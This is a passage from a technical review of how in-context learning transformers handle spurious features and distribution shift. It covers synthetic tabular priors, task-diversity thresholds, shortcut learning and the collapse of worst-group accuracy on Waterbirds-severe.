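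They also used the held-out categories to choose the learning rate, because accuracy on the training categories was too close to 100% to distinguish the candidates. With only three candidates, this is unlikely to have changed the results much. It matters more for the smallest differences, such as the 0.05-point lead over GroupDRO at 400 examples. About half of the 8,192 test queries were grafted, so that lead is roughly two queries per run.

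### Spurious columns in synthetic tables

Fully synthetic data can vary the tasks much more. A prior-data fitted network, such as TabPFN, is a transformer trained on many artificial tables, each with its own rule linking the columns to the label, so that it can predict in context on real tables. The program that generates the artificial tables determines the assumptions the network applies to a new one. If no artificial table has a column that predicts the label in the context examples but not in the queries, training does not penalize the network for relying on such columns.

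Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, added columns of this kind to a generator called O'PRIOR, which they developed at the company Lexsi Labs. They first standardise the label, subtracting the mean of the context labels and dividing by their standard deviation. Calling the result ỹ, they fill a spurious column as follows:

in context rows: x = λỹ + ε

in query rows: x = sρλỹ + ε.

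Here λ sets the strength of the correlation and ε is random noise. For the queries, the factor ρ (0 < ρ ≤ 1) can weaken the correlation, and the sign s (+1 or −1) reverses it when s = −1.

For example, suppose two classes are equally common, so that ỹ is +1 for the first and −1 for the second, and that λ = 2 and ρ = 0.5. In the in-context examples, the column averages 2 for the first class and −2 for the second. If s = +1, its averages for the queries are 1 and −1, so it is still useful but less reliable. If s = −1, they are −1 and 1, so a model that relies on the column will tend to predict the wrong class.

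Unlike the grafted coordinates, these columns always keep some relation to the query's label. What training rewards therefore depends on how often the relation reverses. If a fraction q of the columns reverse, the average slope linking column to label among the queries is

(1 − 2q) × ρλ,

for given values of ρ and λ. With q = ½, the slope averages zero, and a model that cannot tell which columns will reverse gains nothing on average from a linear use of them. With a smaller q, training still rewards some reliance on the column. A model might also learn to recognise a spurious column from the way the generator makes it, as a straight-line function of the label plus noise. Spurious columns in real tables may look quite different.

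Bouadi and colleagues trained small networks on 40,000 tables from each version of the generator, keeping the network and the training budget fixed. They tested the networks on 52 real classification datasets from the TabArena and OpenML-CC18 collections. The spurious columns were part of a "shift" component that also included hidden confounders, rescaled query columns and drift over time. No version of the generator added or removed the spurious columns alone, so the results show only the effect of the whole component.

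The table gives three measures for each collection. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. F1, averaged over classes, balances missed cases against false alarms. "Basic" tables use one type of rule each, while "hybrid" tables combine several.

| Training tables | TabArena: AUC | Accuracy | F1 | CC18: AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
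| Basic | 0.788 | 0.809 | 0.556 | 0.741 | 0.664 | 0.493 |
| Basic, with shifts | 0.801 | 0.813 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 0.697 | 0.502 |
| Basic and hybrid | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.588 | 0.831 | 0.743 | 0.591 |
| Basic and hybrid, with shifts | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.573 | 0.806 | 0.717 | 0.527 |
| Full O'PRIOR | 0.819 | 0.821 | 0.583 | 0.825 | 0.724 | 0.569 |

Adding the shift component to the basic tables improved five of the six measures, but adding it to the more varied mixture of basic and hybrid tables made all six worse. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that the shifts bring complementary gains, but this holds only for the basic tables. They also report that combining hybrid tables with shifts improves every measure, but they compare this combination with basic tables and shifts, so the improvement comes from the hybrid tables. The full version, which also adds missing values and other irregularities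 and makes the tables harder as training proceeds, scored below the basic and hybrid mixture on every measure.

Training with spurious columns could worsen results on ordinary benchmarks even if the columns work as intended, because a network that has learned to rely less on strong predictors will underuse them when the context and queries come from the same distribution. Bouadi and colleagues similarly say that the columns should help most on shifted test data, which these benchmarks do not fully capture. They left tests on such data to future work, so it is still unknown whether the networks discount spurious columns.

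Bouadi and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the layers of the trained networks. On a dataset of image segments, probe accuracy rose from 32% in the first layer to 83% in the sixth after training on full O'PRIOR tables. With the strongest existing generator, it reached 53% in the sixth layer. They partly credit the shift component, which they say discourages reliance on brittle shortcuts. But the probes measured how well the layers encode the class, and the only version of O'PRIOR they probed was the full one, so the results don't show how much the shift component contributed.

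Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained *TAFFY*, a more recent tabular model, on data that varied within each context as well as between tasks. They built half of the training tasks by mixing rows from up to four environments, which they made by changing parts of one causal process or the way rows were sampled from it. By the end of training, the mixed contexts gave a better average rank on a large collection of classification datasets than keeping the same kinds of environments in separate tasks, and the advantage grew as training continued.

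This suggests that variation is more useful to an in-context learner when it can compare the variants side by side. However, these results cover only ordinary accuracy, and the training does not reproduce the problem of spurious features. The network is not given the environment each row came from, and the queries come from the same environments as the context. A column that predicts the label across the whole mixture will therefore usually predict it for the queries too, so training does little to discourage the network from using it.

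## How much task diversity is needed, and diversity of what?

"Task diversity" can mean the number of different tasks in the training set, the range those tasks cover, or the number of kinds of task. These can vary independently. For example, a training set of ten thousand linear rules with nearly equal slopes has many tasks, but they cover a narrow range and are all of one kind.

Researchers have studied all three, but nearly always with in-context regression, where the transformer predicts a number and no feature is spurious. Applying their results to spurious features is therefore an inference.

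### The number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can solve new ones. Each task was a vector w of eight numbers, and each example paired a random input x with y = w·x + noise. They drew M task vectors from a Gaussian distribution and kept them fixed. Each training sequence contained up to 16 examples generated from one of these vectors, with fresh inputs and noise. The test tasks were new vectors from the same Gaussian.

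They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One is the Bayesian estimator that assumes only the M training tasks can occur. It weights each training vector wᵢ in proportion to

exp( −(1/(2σ²)) × the sum over the examples of (y − wᵢ·x)² ),

where σ² is the noise variance (0.25 here), and predicts with the weighted average of the vectors. The other is ridge regression, which is the best predictor if any vector from the Gaussian can occur. It estimates w as

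(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the context inputs, y lists their values and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task has a single slope, the only training slopes are −1 and 2, and a new task has a slope of 0.8. Given 16 examples with x = 1 and an average y of 0.8, ridge regression estimates the slope as 16 × 0.8 / 16.25 = 0.79. The Bayesian estimator wrongly puts almost all its weight on 2, the nearer training slope, and more examples increase that weight.

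With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian estimator, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of training sequences while keeping the tasks the same. With 16,384 tasks or fewer, the extra sequences generally made the transformer more like the Bayesian estimator, but with 32,768 or more, they made it more like ridge regression.

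To solve new tasks, a transformer must differ from the Bayesian estimator, which can only average the training vectors. That estimator has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks, so a transformer that minimised its training loss perfectly would match it and also fail on new tasks. Above the task diversity threshold, the transformer was nearly optimal on new tasks but did not reach the lowest possible training loss.

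Imprecise memory does not explain this success. The transformer still did better when the researchers gave the Bayesian estimator a blurred version of the training tasks, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. Undertraining is also an unlikely explanation, because the threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks when they trained a smaller transformer four times as long. Below that threshold, the smaller transformer first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the Bayesian estimator, much as in-context learning faded in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

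The threshold depends on the problem and the model. It was roughly 16,000 tasks in 8 dimensions, 33,000 in 16 and 66,000 in 32. Weight decay lowered it, at some cost in accuracy. For linear classification, *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) derives a sufficient number of training tasks that grows in proportion to

dk/R²,

where d is the input dimension, k is the dimension of a subspace that the tasks share, and R is the strength of the class signal. With that many training tasks, the number of context examples needed for a new task depends on k instead of d. *Learning to grok* (2024) studied modular arithmetic and also found that the number of training tasks largely determined whether a transformer could solve new ones.

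The number of category pairs in the iNaturalist experiment, 18,145, falls between 16,384 and 32,768 by coincidence. The inputs had 768 dimensions instead of 8, the pairs overlapped because they came from only 191 categories, and permutation gave each pair a practically unlimited number of versions.

A large set of tasks may not need to make up most of the training data. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a mixture with 90% of the weight on a fixed set of major tasks and 10% on a pool of minor ones. If the pool is large, each minor task is too rare to memorise, so the transformer has to develop a strategy that uses the context.

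### The range of tasks

Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same distribution. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues left part of the task space out of training. Each task was a vector of length 1 in 10 dimensions, so the tasks formed the surface of a sphere. The training tasks came from a spherical cap, which contains every vector within a chosen angle, the half-angle, of a fixed direction, the pole. A half-angle of 90° gives a hemisphere, and 180° gives the whole sphere. In the main experiment, each sequence had 50 examples of a newly drawn task, so the number of tasks was unlimited and only their range varied.

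Transformers trained on caps with half-angles below about 120° did well inside the cap but were less accurate outside it. At about 120° and above, they did well on the whole sphere, including tasks near the opposite pole that were at least 55° from any training task. The threshold was about 135° with noisy examples and in a classification version of the problem. These thresholds are approximate because the researchers tested half-angles at 15° intervals.

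In 10 dimensions, the successful caps left out very little of the sphere. Most of the surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap contains about 94% of it and a 135° cap more than 99%. But this share does not seem to determine the threshold, because the change also came at around 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap contains only 75% of the sphere. Using two or three layers instead of ten did not move the threshold.

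As in the experiment with a fixed number of tasks, the best predictor for the training tasks does not generalise, because a Bayesian estimator that assumes the task vector is in the cap gives no weight to vectors outside it. But with few examples, transformers trained on narrow caps were more accurate inside the cap than ordinary least squares, because their weights already encoded roughly where the task vector would be.

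Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models to see how range and number interact. They combined 12 half-angles with 10 numbers of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and ran each combination four times. The models fell into three phases:

| Phase | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tasks | poor | poor |
| Enough tasks, narrow range | good | poor |
| Enough tasks, wide range | good | good |

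Good predictions across the sphere required both a large number of tasks and a wide range of them. A few tasks spread over a large cap left wide gaps between them, and even an unlimited supply of tasks from a narrow cap was not enough.

### Inside and outside the span

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of task range for linear attention, a simplified one-layer transformer. In this theory, each task vector comes from one of several Gaussian distributions, each confined to its own subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. The span of these subspaces is the set of all sums of vectors from them.

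Their theorems describe the best linear attention model when contexts are very long in both training and testing. Let q be the dimension of the span and σ² the noise variance. The expected squared error on new tasks is

σ² if the test tasks lie in the span,

q sin²θ + σ² if they come from a q-dimensional subspace tilted out of the span by an angle θ.

The first value is the lowest possible, even for tasks that could not have appeared in training. The second value does not fall as the context grows.

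A three-dimensional example shows why. Suppose half of the training tasks use only the first coordinate, with w = (a, 0, 0), and the other half use only the second, with w = (0, b, 0). Their span is the plane of all vectors (a, b, 0). Linear attention averages y times x over the context. With inputs of variance 1, this average approaches w as the number of examples grows. The model then multiplies the average by a matrix learned in training. No training task uses the third coordinate, so the average's third coordinate is just noise, and the best matrix sets it to zero.

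| Test task w | In the span? | Vector used for prediction | Error beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | yes | (3, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 2, 0) | yes | (3, 2, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1) | no | (3, 2, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 4) | no | (0, 0, 0) | 16 |

The model handles (3, 2, 0) correctly although no training task combined the two coordinates. When w has a third coordinate, the extra error is the squared length of the part of w outside the span. In the theorem, the test vectors have an average squared length of q, and a tilt of θ puts a fraction sin²θ of this outside the span, so the extra error is q sin²θ.

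Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a GPT-2-style transformer. They trained it on two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space, and with long contexts its error was close to zero inside the subspaces' span but not outside it. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) similarly describes the transformer as in training storing the geometry that a family of tasks shares, then using the context mainly to locate the new task within that family.

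The span theorem does not explain the 120° threshold. It requires the training tasks to span the test tasks, and even a narrow cap contains 10 linearly independent vectors, enough to span the whole space. By that criterion every cap should have been wide enough, but the narrower ones were not. One possible reason is that the Gaussian tasks of Kwon and colleagues include the opposite of every vector, while the tasks in a narrow cap all point roughly the same way. A full transformer can store that regularity in its weights and then fail on tasks that break it.

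### The number of kinds of task

In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, the source of the word-selection experiment described earlier, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) also trained transformers on up to six kinds of synthetic task. The table gives the average number of training steps before the loss left its plateau. In sparse parity, each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the label is the product of two coordinates that the transformer has to identify from the examples.

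| Kinds of task in training | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Sparse parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

The batch size stayed the same, so each of the six kinds of task supplied only a sixth of the sequences. The transformer therefore left the plateau after seeing about 110 times fewer linear-regression sequences than when it trained on linear regression alone.

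During the plateau, the transformers used the context to identify the kind of task but not the particular function. For example, they applied the same average function to every linear-regression sequence. Kim and colleagues suggest that the different kinds of task share some structure that is hard to learn, and that training on several forms of it makes it easier to learn. In support of this, a transformer that had just left the plateau on one kind of task quickly learned another kind.

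It is unclear what the shared structure consists of. Training first on pure retrieval, which an induction head can do, did not significantly shorten the plateaus, although queries copied from the context did shorten them in the iNaturalist experiment. Mixing tasks does not always help. When Kim and colleagues added sequences generated by random automata, the other tasks' plateaus became shorter but the automata task's did not.

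Kwon and colleagues derive a weaker version of this effect for linear attention. Suppose one kind of task uses directions 1 and 2, and another uses directions 1 and 3. Direction 1 is useful for both, so the model learns it first, which then speeds up learning of the other two. Compared with training on a single kind of task that uses all three directions, the slow initial phase shrinks by a factor of about

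(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ), with κ = s/(s + u/2),

where s is the number of shared directions and u the number of unshared ones. Here s = 1 and u = 2, so κ = 0.5 and the factor is 0.88. The largest possible saving is about 17%, whereas Kim and colleagues saw reductions of more than 90%. The theory supports the idea of shared structure but accounts for only a small part of the speed-up.

A transformer that trains faster may still fail on a new kind of task. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of function classes. One mixture combined linear functions that used all 20 input coordinates with linear functions that used only two. Given 16 examples, a transformer trained on this mixture did about as well on each class as a transformer trained on that class alone, so having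 to choose between the classes barely hurt its performance.

Transformers performed poorly on functions outside their training classes. Those trained only on functions of two coordinates did badly on functions of all 20 coordinates. A transformer trained on straight lines and sine waves could predict either, but its predictions became erratic when the examples came from the sum of a line and a sine wave, unless one of the two dominated. It also failed on sine waves with frequencies far from those common in training.

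The failure on sums seems to conflict with the span theorem, because a line plus a wave lies in the span of the training functions. Kwon and colleagues found that a transformer trained on three cosine functions separately could predict combinations of them. This may have worked because the three functions were fixed, so three coefficients described every combination, while the waves in the other experiment could have any frequency. Training on functions that cover the span may help only when the span has few dimensions.

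### Can more variety remove a shortcut?

In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) discuss statistical shortcuts, their term for properties of the training distribution, such as how widely the inputs vary, that a transformer stores in its weights. They trained transformers to predict both a value and its uncertainty, using a pool of either 4,096 or 65,536 regression tasks with noise levels of around 1. On similar tasks, both transformers came close to the best possible predictor.

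They then changed the average noise level to 0.5, 2 or 4. The best predictor for the training distribution starts with the wrong estimate of the noise level but corrects it as examples accumulate. The transformers' uncertainty estimates differed from that predictor's, especially under the larger shifts, but the difference was smaller for the transformer trained on the larger pool.

Liu and colleagues conclude only that a larger pool "may remove some of these statistical shortcuts". They did not identify a shortcut in one transformer and show that it was missing from the other. A spurious feature is also a different problem, because it misleads the transformer through a correlation in the context. If the background predicts the label in every context and every training query, training on a larger pool of such tasks favors using the background even more.

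Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied what happens when the shortcut itself varies. In their sequences, a trigger token appears twice, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger, ℓ, always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. The answer is therefore at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger at position 2ℓ + 3, so a model can find the answer from position alone. This shortcut works on every training sequence but fails if the two gaps differ.

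They proved that the variety of gaps determines what a one-layer transformer learns under a simplified form of training. If gap ℓ has probability p(ℓ), the relevant quantity is

R = (the largest value of p(ℓ)/ℓ) / (the sum of p(ℓ)/ℓ over all gaps).

R is 1 for a single gap, 0.14 for equally likely gaps from 10 to 19, and 0.04 for equally likely gaps from 10 to 109. If R is low enough, the transformer learns to find the earlier trigger, which works for any pair of gaps. If R is too high, it relies on position and fails on some new sequences. Both thresholds for R are roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of different trigger tokens. The positional shortcut needs a separate association for each gap, so varied gaps divide its training signal among many associations, while every sequence with a given trigger strengthens the same association with that trigger.

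Varying the gaps stopped the model from relying on this shortcut, even though the shortcut never gave a wrong answer in training. It worked because the variation made the shortcut harder to learn. But a transformer might exploit many different spurious features through one simple rule, such as following the clearest feature. Varying the features would then help only if the training queries included enough cases where that rule failed.

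How the variety is distributed also matters. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts to datasets made of separate parts, with little diversity within each part and large differences between them. By analogy, suppose every bird task had a misleading background and every face task had a misleading link between hair colour and sex. A transformer could learn which feature to discount for each subject instead of inferring it from the in-context examples. Preventing this would require tasks that pair the same subject with different spurious features.

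### A prediction for spurious features

These results suggest that once a transformer has trained on enough class pairs to learn new tasks from context, adding more pairs would do little to help it avoid spurious features. In the iNaturalist experiment, every spurious feature came from the same kind of grafting, so adding more pairs would be like drawing more tasks from a narrow cap. Varying the type and strength of the spurious feature should matter more, because it widens the range of tasks and makes a fixed preference for the clearer feature unreliable.

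The comparison with regression has two weaknesses. The angle between two linear tasks naturally measures how different they are, but we have no comparable measure for a grafted feature and a photographic background, so nobody can say in advance how much variety is enough. Also, enough regression examples determine the task, but examples from one source may not show which feature is spurious. When they don't, more varied training can only change which feature the transformer uses by default.

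An experiment could test the prediction by varying the number of class pairs and the variety of spurious features separately. Researchers could train transformers on 10, 40 or all 191 of the iNaturalist training categories, which gives 45, 780 or 18,145 pairs. For each number of categories, they could use three sets of spurious features:

| Set | Spurious features in training |
|---|---|
| Narrow | the original grafting, with 10% minority examples |
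| Varied strength | grafting of up to three quarters of the coordinates, with 2% to 40% minority examples |
| Varied type and strength | the same, plus vectors of random direction and length added to the embeddings |

Every transformer would train on the same number of sequences, with permuted coordinates and balanced queries. The test would use new categories and a type of spurious feature absent from all the training sets, such as real backgrounds pasted behind the animals. It should also include the swapped task, in which the background determines the label and the animal is spurious. Running 1-NN and ERM on the same contexts would show whether the test is hard enough to be informative.

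The most useful comparison starts from 780 pairs, because transformers trained on only 45 might fail just from having too few tasks. If the prediction is right, switching from the narrow set to the most varied one should raise minority-group accuracy more than increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 18,145. If the extra pairs help more, the analogy with regression is misleading, and it would be better to collect more categories.

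## Where do these learners fail under distribution shift?

The clearest failure is on Waterbirds-severe, where an added vector makes the background far more prominent in the embeddings than in ordinary Waterbirds. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their best iNaturalist transformer on it, which was trained with permutation, balanced queries, repeated-example queries and group labels. With 256 examples, its worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on ordinary Waterbirds but 2.3% on Waterbirds-severe.

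| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-severe | Group labels | 32 examples | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on iNaturalist | yes | 0.5% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Transformer trained on Waterbirds-severe | yes | 82.4% | 86.6% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| 1-NN | no | 27.9% | 45.0% | 52.6% | 61.7% |
| ERM | no | 35.3% | 29.5% | 45.8% | 65.4% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 17.6% | 45.5% | 65.1% | 78.6% |

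Random guessing would give about 50% in every group. A score near zero means the model is wrong about nearly every image in some group, as it would be if it relied almost entirely on the background. The transformer trained on ordinary Waterbirds failed the same way.

The problem lies in what the transformer learned from the iNaturalist sequences. It had learned to use group labels on grafted images, but this skill did not carry over to Waterbirds-severe. The context contained enough information. With 256 examples, it held about 13 images from each minority group and a group label for every image, and GroupDRO reached 78.6% with the same data. The network could also learn the task, since a transformer of almost the same design reached 90.8% after training on Waterbirds-severe itself.

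### How strong the background has to be

Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the length of the added vector from zero (ordinary Waterbirds) to the average embedding length (Waterbirds-severe). The transformer remained accurate until the vector reached about 40% of that average, and then its worst-group accuracy collapsed.

They suggest that the added vector is much harder to handle than the grafted features, and that the transformer may have specialised in grafting. Grafting changes only some coordinates, while the added vector changes practically all of them and shifts all images with the same background by the same amount.

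The results at different lengths suggest that the vector's strength matters more than its density. A vector with 40% of the average embedding length is just as dense as a longer one, and it already makes the background very easy to read. If R is the average embedding length, this vector puts the two backgrounds 0.8R apart along one direction, while the embeddings' own spread along a typical direction is at most about 0.04R. The transformer can evidently cope with a dense and obvious background feature, as long as it is not too strong.

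One simple rule would produce this pattern. Suppose the transformer compares the query with the average embedding of each class, and let D be the distance between the average waterbird and the average landbird without the added vector. If the vector has length cR, and 90% of each class has its usual background, a typical minority-group query is closer to the right average only if

D² > 3.2 c²R².

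This requires D to exceed 0.72R at c = 0.4 and 1.79R at c = 1, where theTHRESHOLD is close to D's maximum of 2R. On grafted images, the same rule works as long as the grafted coordinates account for less than 56% of the squared difference between the classes. Their expected share was never above 26%, so training on grafted images would hardly have penalised the rule.

Nobody has tested whether the transformer works this way. Measuring D would be a first check, since the rule predicts a collapse near c = D/(1.79R).

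### Why permutation makes the failure worse

Dimension permutation helped in most of the earlier experiments, but on Waterbirds-severe it turns a partial failure into a total one. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 256 examples for all ten versions of the iNaturalist transformer.

| Training on iNaturalist | Waterbirds, no permutation | Waterbirds, permutation | Severe, no permutation | Severe, permutation |
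|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 89.7% | 56.9% | 0.0% |
| Balanced queries | 84.6% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 0.0% |
| Balanced and repeated-example queries | 84.7% | 91.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Balanced queries, group labels | 84.3% | 91.0% | 62.3% | 0.4% |
| Balanced and repeated-example queries, group labels | 85.4% | 92.2% | 61.9% | 2.3% |

Every version with permutation beat every version without it on ordinary Waterbirds, but the reverse was true on Waterbirds-severe. Even there, the versions without permutation scored only 57% to 64%, not far above guessing, and results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.4 points for balanced queries alone. The gap between the two groups is still too large to be noise, and Harutyunyan and colleagues don't explain it.

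A possible reason is that a transformer trained without permutation can learn which directions in the embeddings usually distinguish species and give less weight to the others. The averages of the 191 training categories differ along at most 190 directions, so a random vector in 768 dimensions would have only about a quarter of its squared length within them. Permutation prevents this filtering because it changes the informative directions with every sequence, so the transformer has to use whatever separates the current examples. In the linear theory of Kwon and colleagues, ignoring directions outside the span of the training tasks caused errors, but here it would give some protection.

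Results with very short contexts fit this explanation. With 16 examples or fewer, the contexts probably contain no minority-group images, and the conventional methods score close to zero. The transformers trained without permutation still score between 48% and 55%, so whatever keeps them from following the background completely must come from their weights. Adding a vector along a direction that distinguishes species would test this directly. If the explanation is right, it should remove most of their advantage.

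Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, studied a related trade-off in linear regression with simplified attention. If the inputs have the same covariance (the same variances and correlations) in every training context, the model stores that covariance in its weights. Suppose the variance along one direction then changes to r times its training value. With long contexts and L layers, the error along that direction, as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero, is

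(1 − r)^(2L).

With six layers, this is 0.0002 for r = 1.5 and 4,096 for r = 3, so the model corrects a moderate change almost perfectly but fails on a larger one.

When Bordelon and colleagues rotated the covariance at random in each context, the model could no longer store it and learned a more general procedure, a form of gradient descent. Permuting the inputs serves a similar purpose. But neither rotation nor permutation changes the size of the variances, and gradient descent with a fixed step size overshoots if a variance is too large. This might be why a more general procedure still fails on Waterbirds-severe, though the analogy is loose because overshooting would make the predictions erratic, whereas the transformers with permutation are consistently wrong.

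### Similar collapses in regression

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher found a similar collapse in tasks without spurious features. They trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials whose inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1, then tested them on coefficients drawn from a wider range, −σ to σ. The examples determine each polynomial exactly, so ordinary polynomial regression makes no error at any σ. The table gives the mean squared error on straight lines for these transformers and for others trained on wider ranges.

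| Training range | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

A wider training range delayed the collapse but made the transformer less precise within the original range. Training on stronger spurious features might likewise raise the 40% limit without removing it. A transformer trained on inputs between 0 and 1 also failed on inputs between −1 and 0, so failure does not require numbers larger than those in training.

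Good performance without a shift is a poor guide to performance under one. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained transformers and simpler set-based networks on ten-dimensional inputs centred on zero, then tested them with the centre moved by 2 or 4 in every coordinate. Typical training inputs are about 3.2 from the origin, while the new centres are 6.3 and 12.6 from it. The transformers did better under the smaller shift, but neither architecture could learn from context under the larger one. The models' ranking without a shift did not predict their ranking with it, much as results on ordinary Waterbirds did not predict the problems under permutation.

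*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) reports a regression experiment in which errors were similar with and without a shift, so not every shift causes a collapse. It explains this by treating the transformer as an approximate Bayesian learner, which can adapt to tasks that were rare in training but not to tasks that training effectively ruled out. Waterbirds-severe is closer to a ruled-out task, because grafting made the spurious feature weaker than the core one in practically every sequence.

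*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the error of a one-layer transformer under a shift and shows that it depends on the geometry of the shift. Goddard and colleagues similarly caution that a transformer's ability to adapt may depend on the type of shift as well as on task diversity. Their experiments changed the range of tasks but kept the input distribution fixed, so their 120° threshold is weak evidence about how a transformer would handle a new vector in the inputs.

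### Normalisation and attention

Naim and colleagues link the collapse to two parts of the architecture, one of which is the layer normalisation just before the output. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This limits the vector's length, so the prediction cannot exceed a fixed bound whatever the context contains. A transformer retrained without this step had no such bound but still failed, with an error of 0.63 at σ = 3 and 35.98 at σ = 10. A bounded output is also unlikely to have caused the failure on Waterbirds-severe, because a classifier's output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold.

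Harutyunyan and colleagues added layer normalisation to the transformer's input only in the iNaturalist runs, because they expected the embeddings' lengths to change on the Waterbirds datasets. Normalisation corrects an embedding's length but not its direction. If the added vector is perpendicular to an embedding of the same length, it makes up half of the sum's squared length, and rescaling does not change that share. Input normalisation is not necessary for the failure, since the transformer trained on ordinary Waterbirds failed without it. It may still make the failure better or worse, but there is no iNaturalist transformer without it to compare against.

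The other part is attention, which gives each context token a weight based on a score. If one token's score exceeds all the others by at least Δ, its weight is at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)),

where n is the number of tokens. With 80 tokens, this minimum is 9% for Δ = 2 and 97% for Δ = 8. Naim and colleagues found that the gap between the two highest scores grew as queries moved outside the training range. In the first layer, the effective number of tokens, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, fell to about 1.8.

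Something similar could happen on Waterbirds-severe. If the background dominates the attention scores, the prediction for a waterbird on land will depend mainly on images with land backgrounds. In a context of 256 examples, these are about 115 landbirds and 13 waterbirds, so averaging their labels gives the wrong answer. Researchers could test this by measuring how much of the attention goes to images with the query's background.

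Narrow attention may be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. When Naim and colleagues flattened the attention of trained transformers, mild flattening made little difference and strong flattening increased the error. Training from scratch with flatter, linear or sparser attention did not prevent the collapse.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, reached a more favourable conclusion for a simplified one-layer model of linear regression. They studied the attention temperature τ, which flattens attention as it rises. In their model, the error has the form

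a/τ² − b/τ + constant,

where a and b depend on the trained weights and the test data. If both are positive, the error is lowest at τ = 2a/b. Changing τ here amounts to multiplying every prediction by the same number, which helps when the predictions are uniformly too large or too small. It would not help a classifier that follows the wrong feature, because multiplying its score by a positive number leaves the predicted label unchanged. Demir and Doğan also report gains for the language models GPT-2 and Llama 2 on questions with noisy examples, where temperature has more complicated effects.

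### The order of the examples

The order of the context examples carries no information in these tasks, but a transformer's predictions can still depend on it, partly because positional encodings mark each token's place. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, repeated the shifts of 2 and 4 with a transformer that gave every token the same positional encoding. It did better than an ordinary transformer under both shifts and was competitive with least squares. Contrary to Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, they also found that a set-based network, which ignores order by design, beat the ordinary transformer under the larger shift.

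A model that ignores the order of its context examples can still collapse under distribution shift. Naim and colleagues trained a network that averages over the context examples and has no attention or positional encodings. Its error at σ = 10 was 41.92, compared with 27.06 for the transformer. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result because Naim and colleagues changed the coefficients, while Chen and colleagues changed the inputs.

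Results without a deliberate shift are also mixed. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) reports that a plain sequence model did much worse than one that ignores the order of its context. But *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning* reports that many order-invariant methods for language models perform worse than ordinary in-context learning. It argues that this is because no earlier method both avoided leaking information and let the examples inform one another.

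None of these studies of saturation, attention or position involved spurious features. Theoretical work has the same gap. *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning* points out that it usually assumes no hidden confounders. Harutyunyan and colleagues used positional encodings in all their transformers, including the one that reached 90.8% after training on Waterbirds-severe, so sensitivity to order cannot be the whole explanation. This sensitivity could still make a learned procedure less general.

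### Why methods fitted to each context degrade less

The conventional methods also lost accuracy on Waterbirds-severe, but they did not collapse. With 256 examples, the drop from ordinary Waterbirds was 30 points for 1-NN, 23 for ERM and 11 for GroupDRO.

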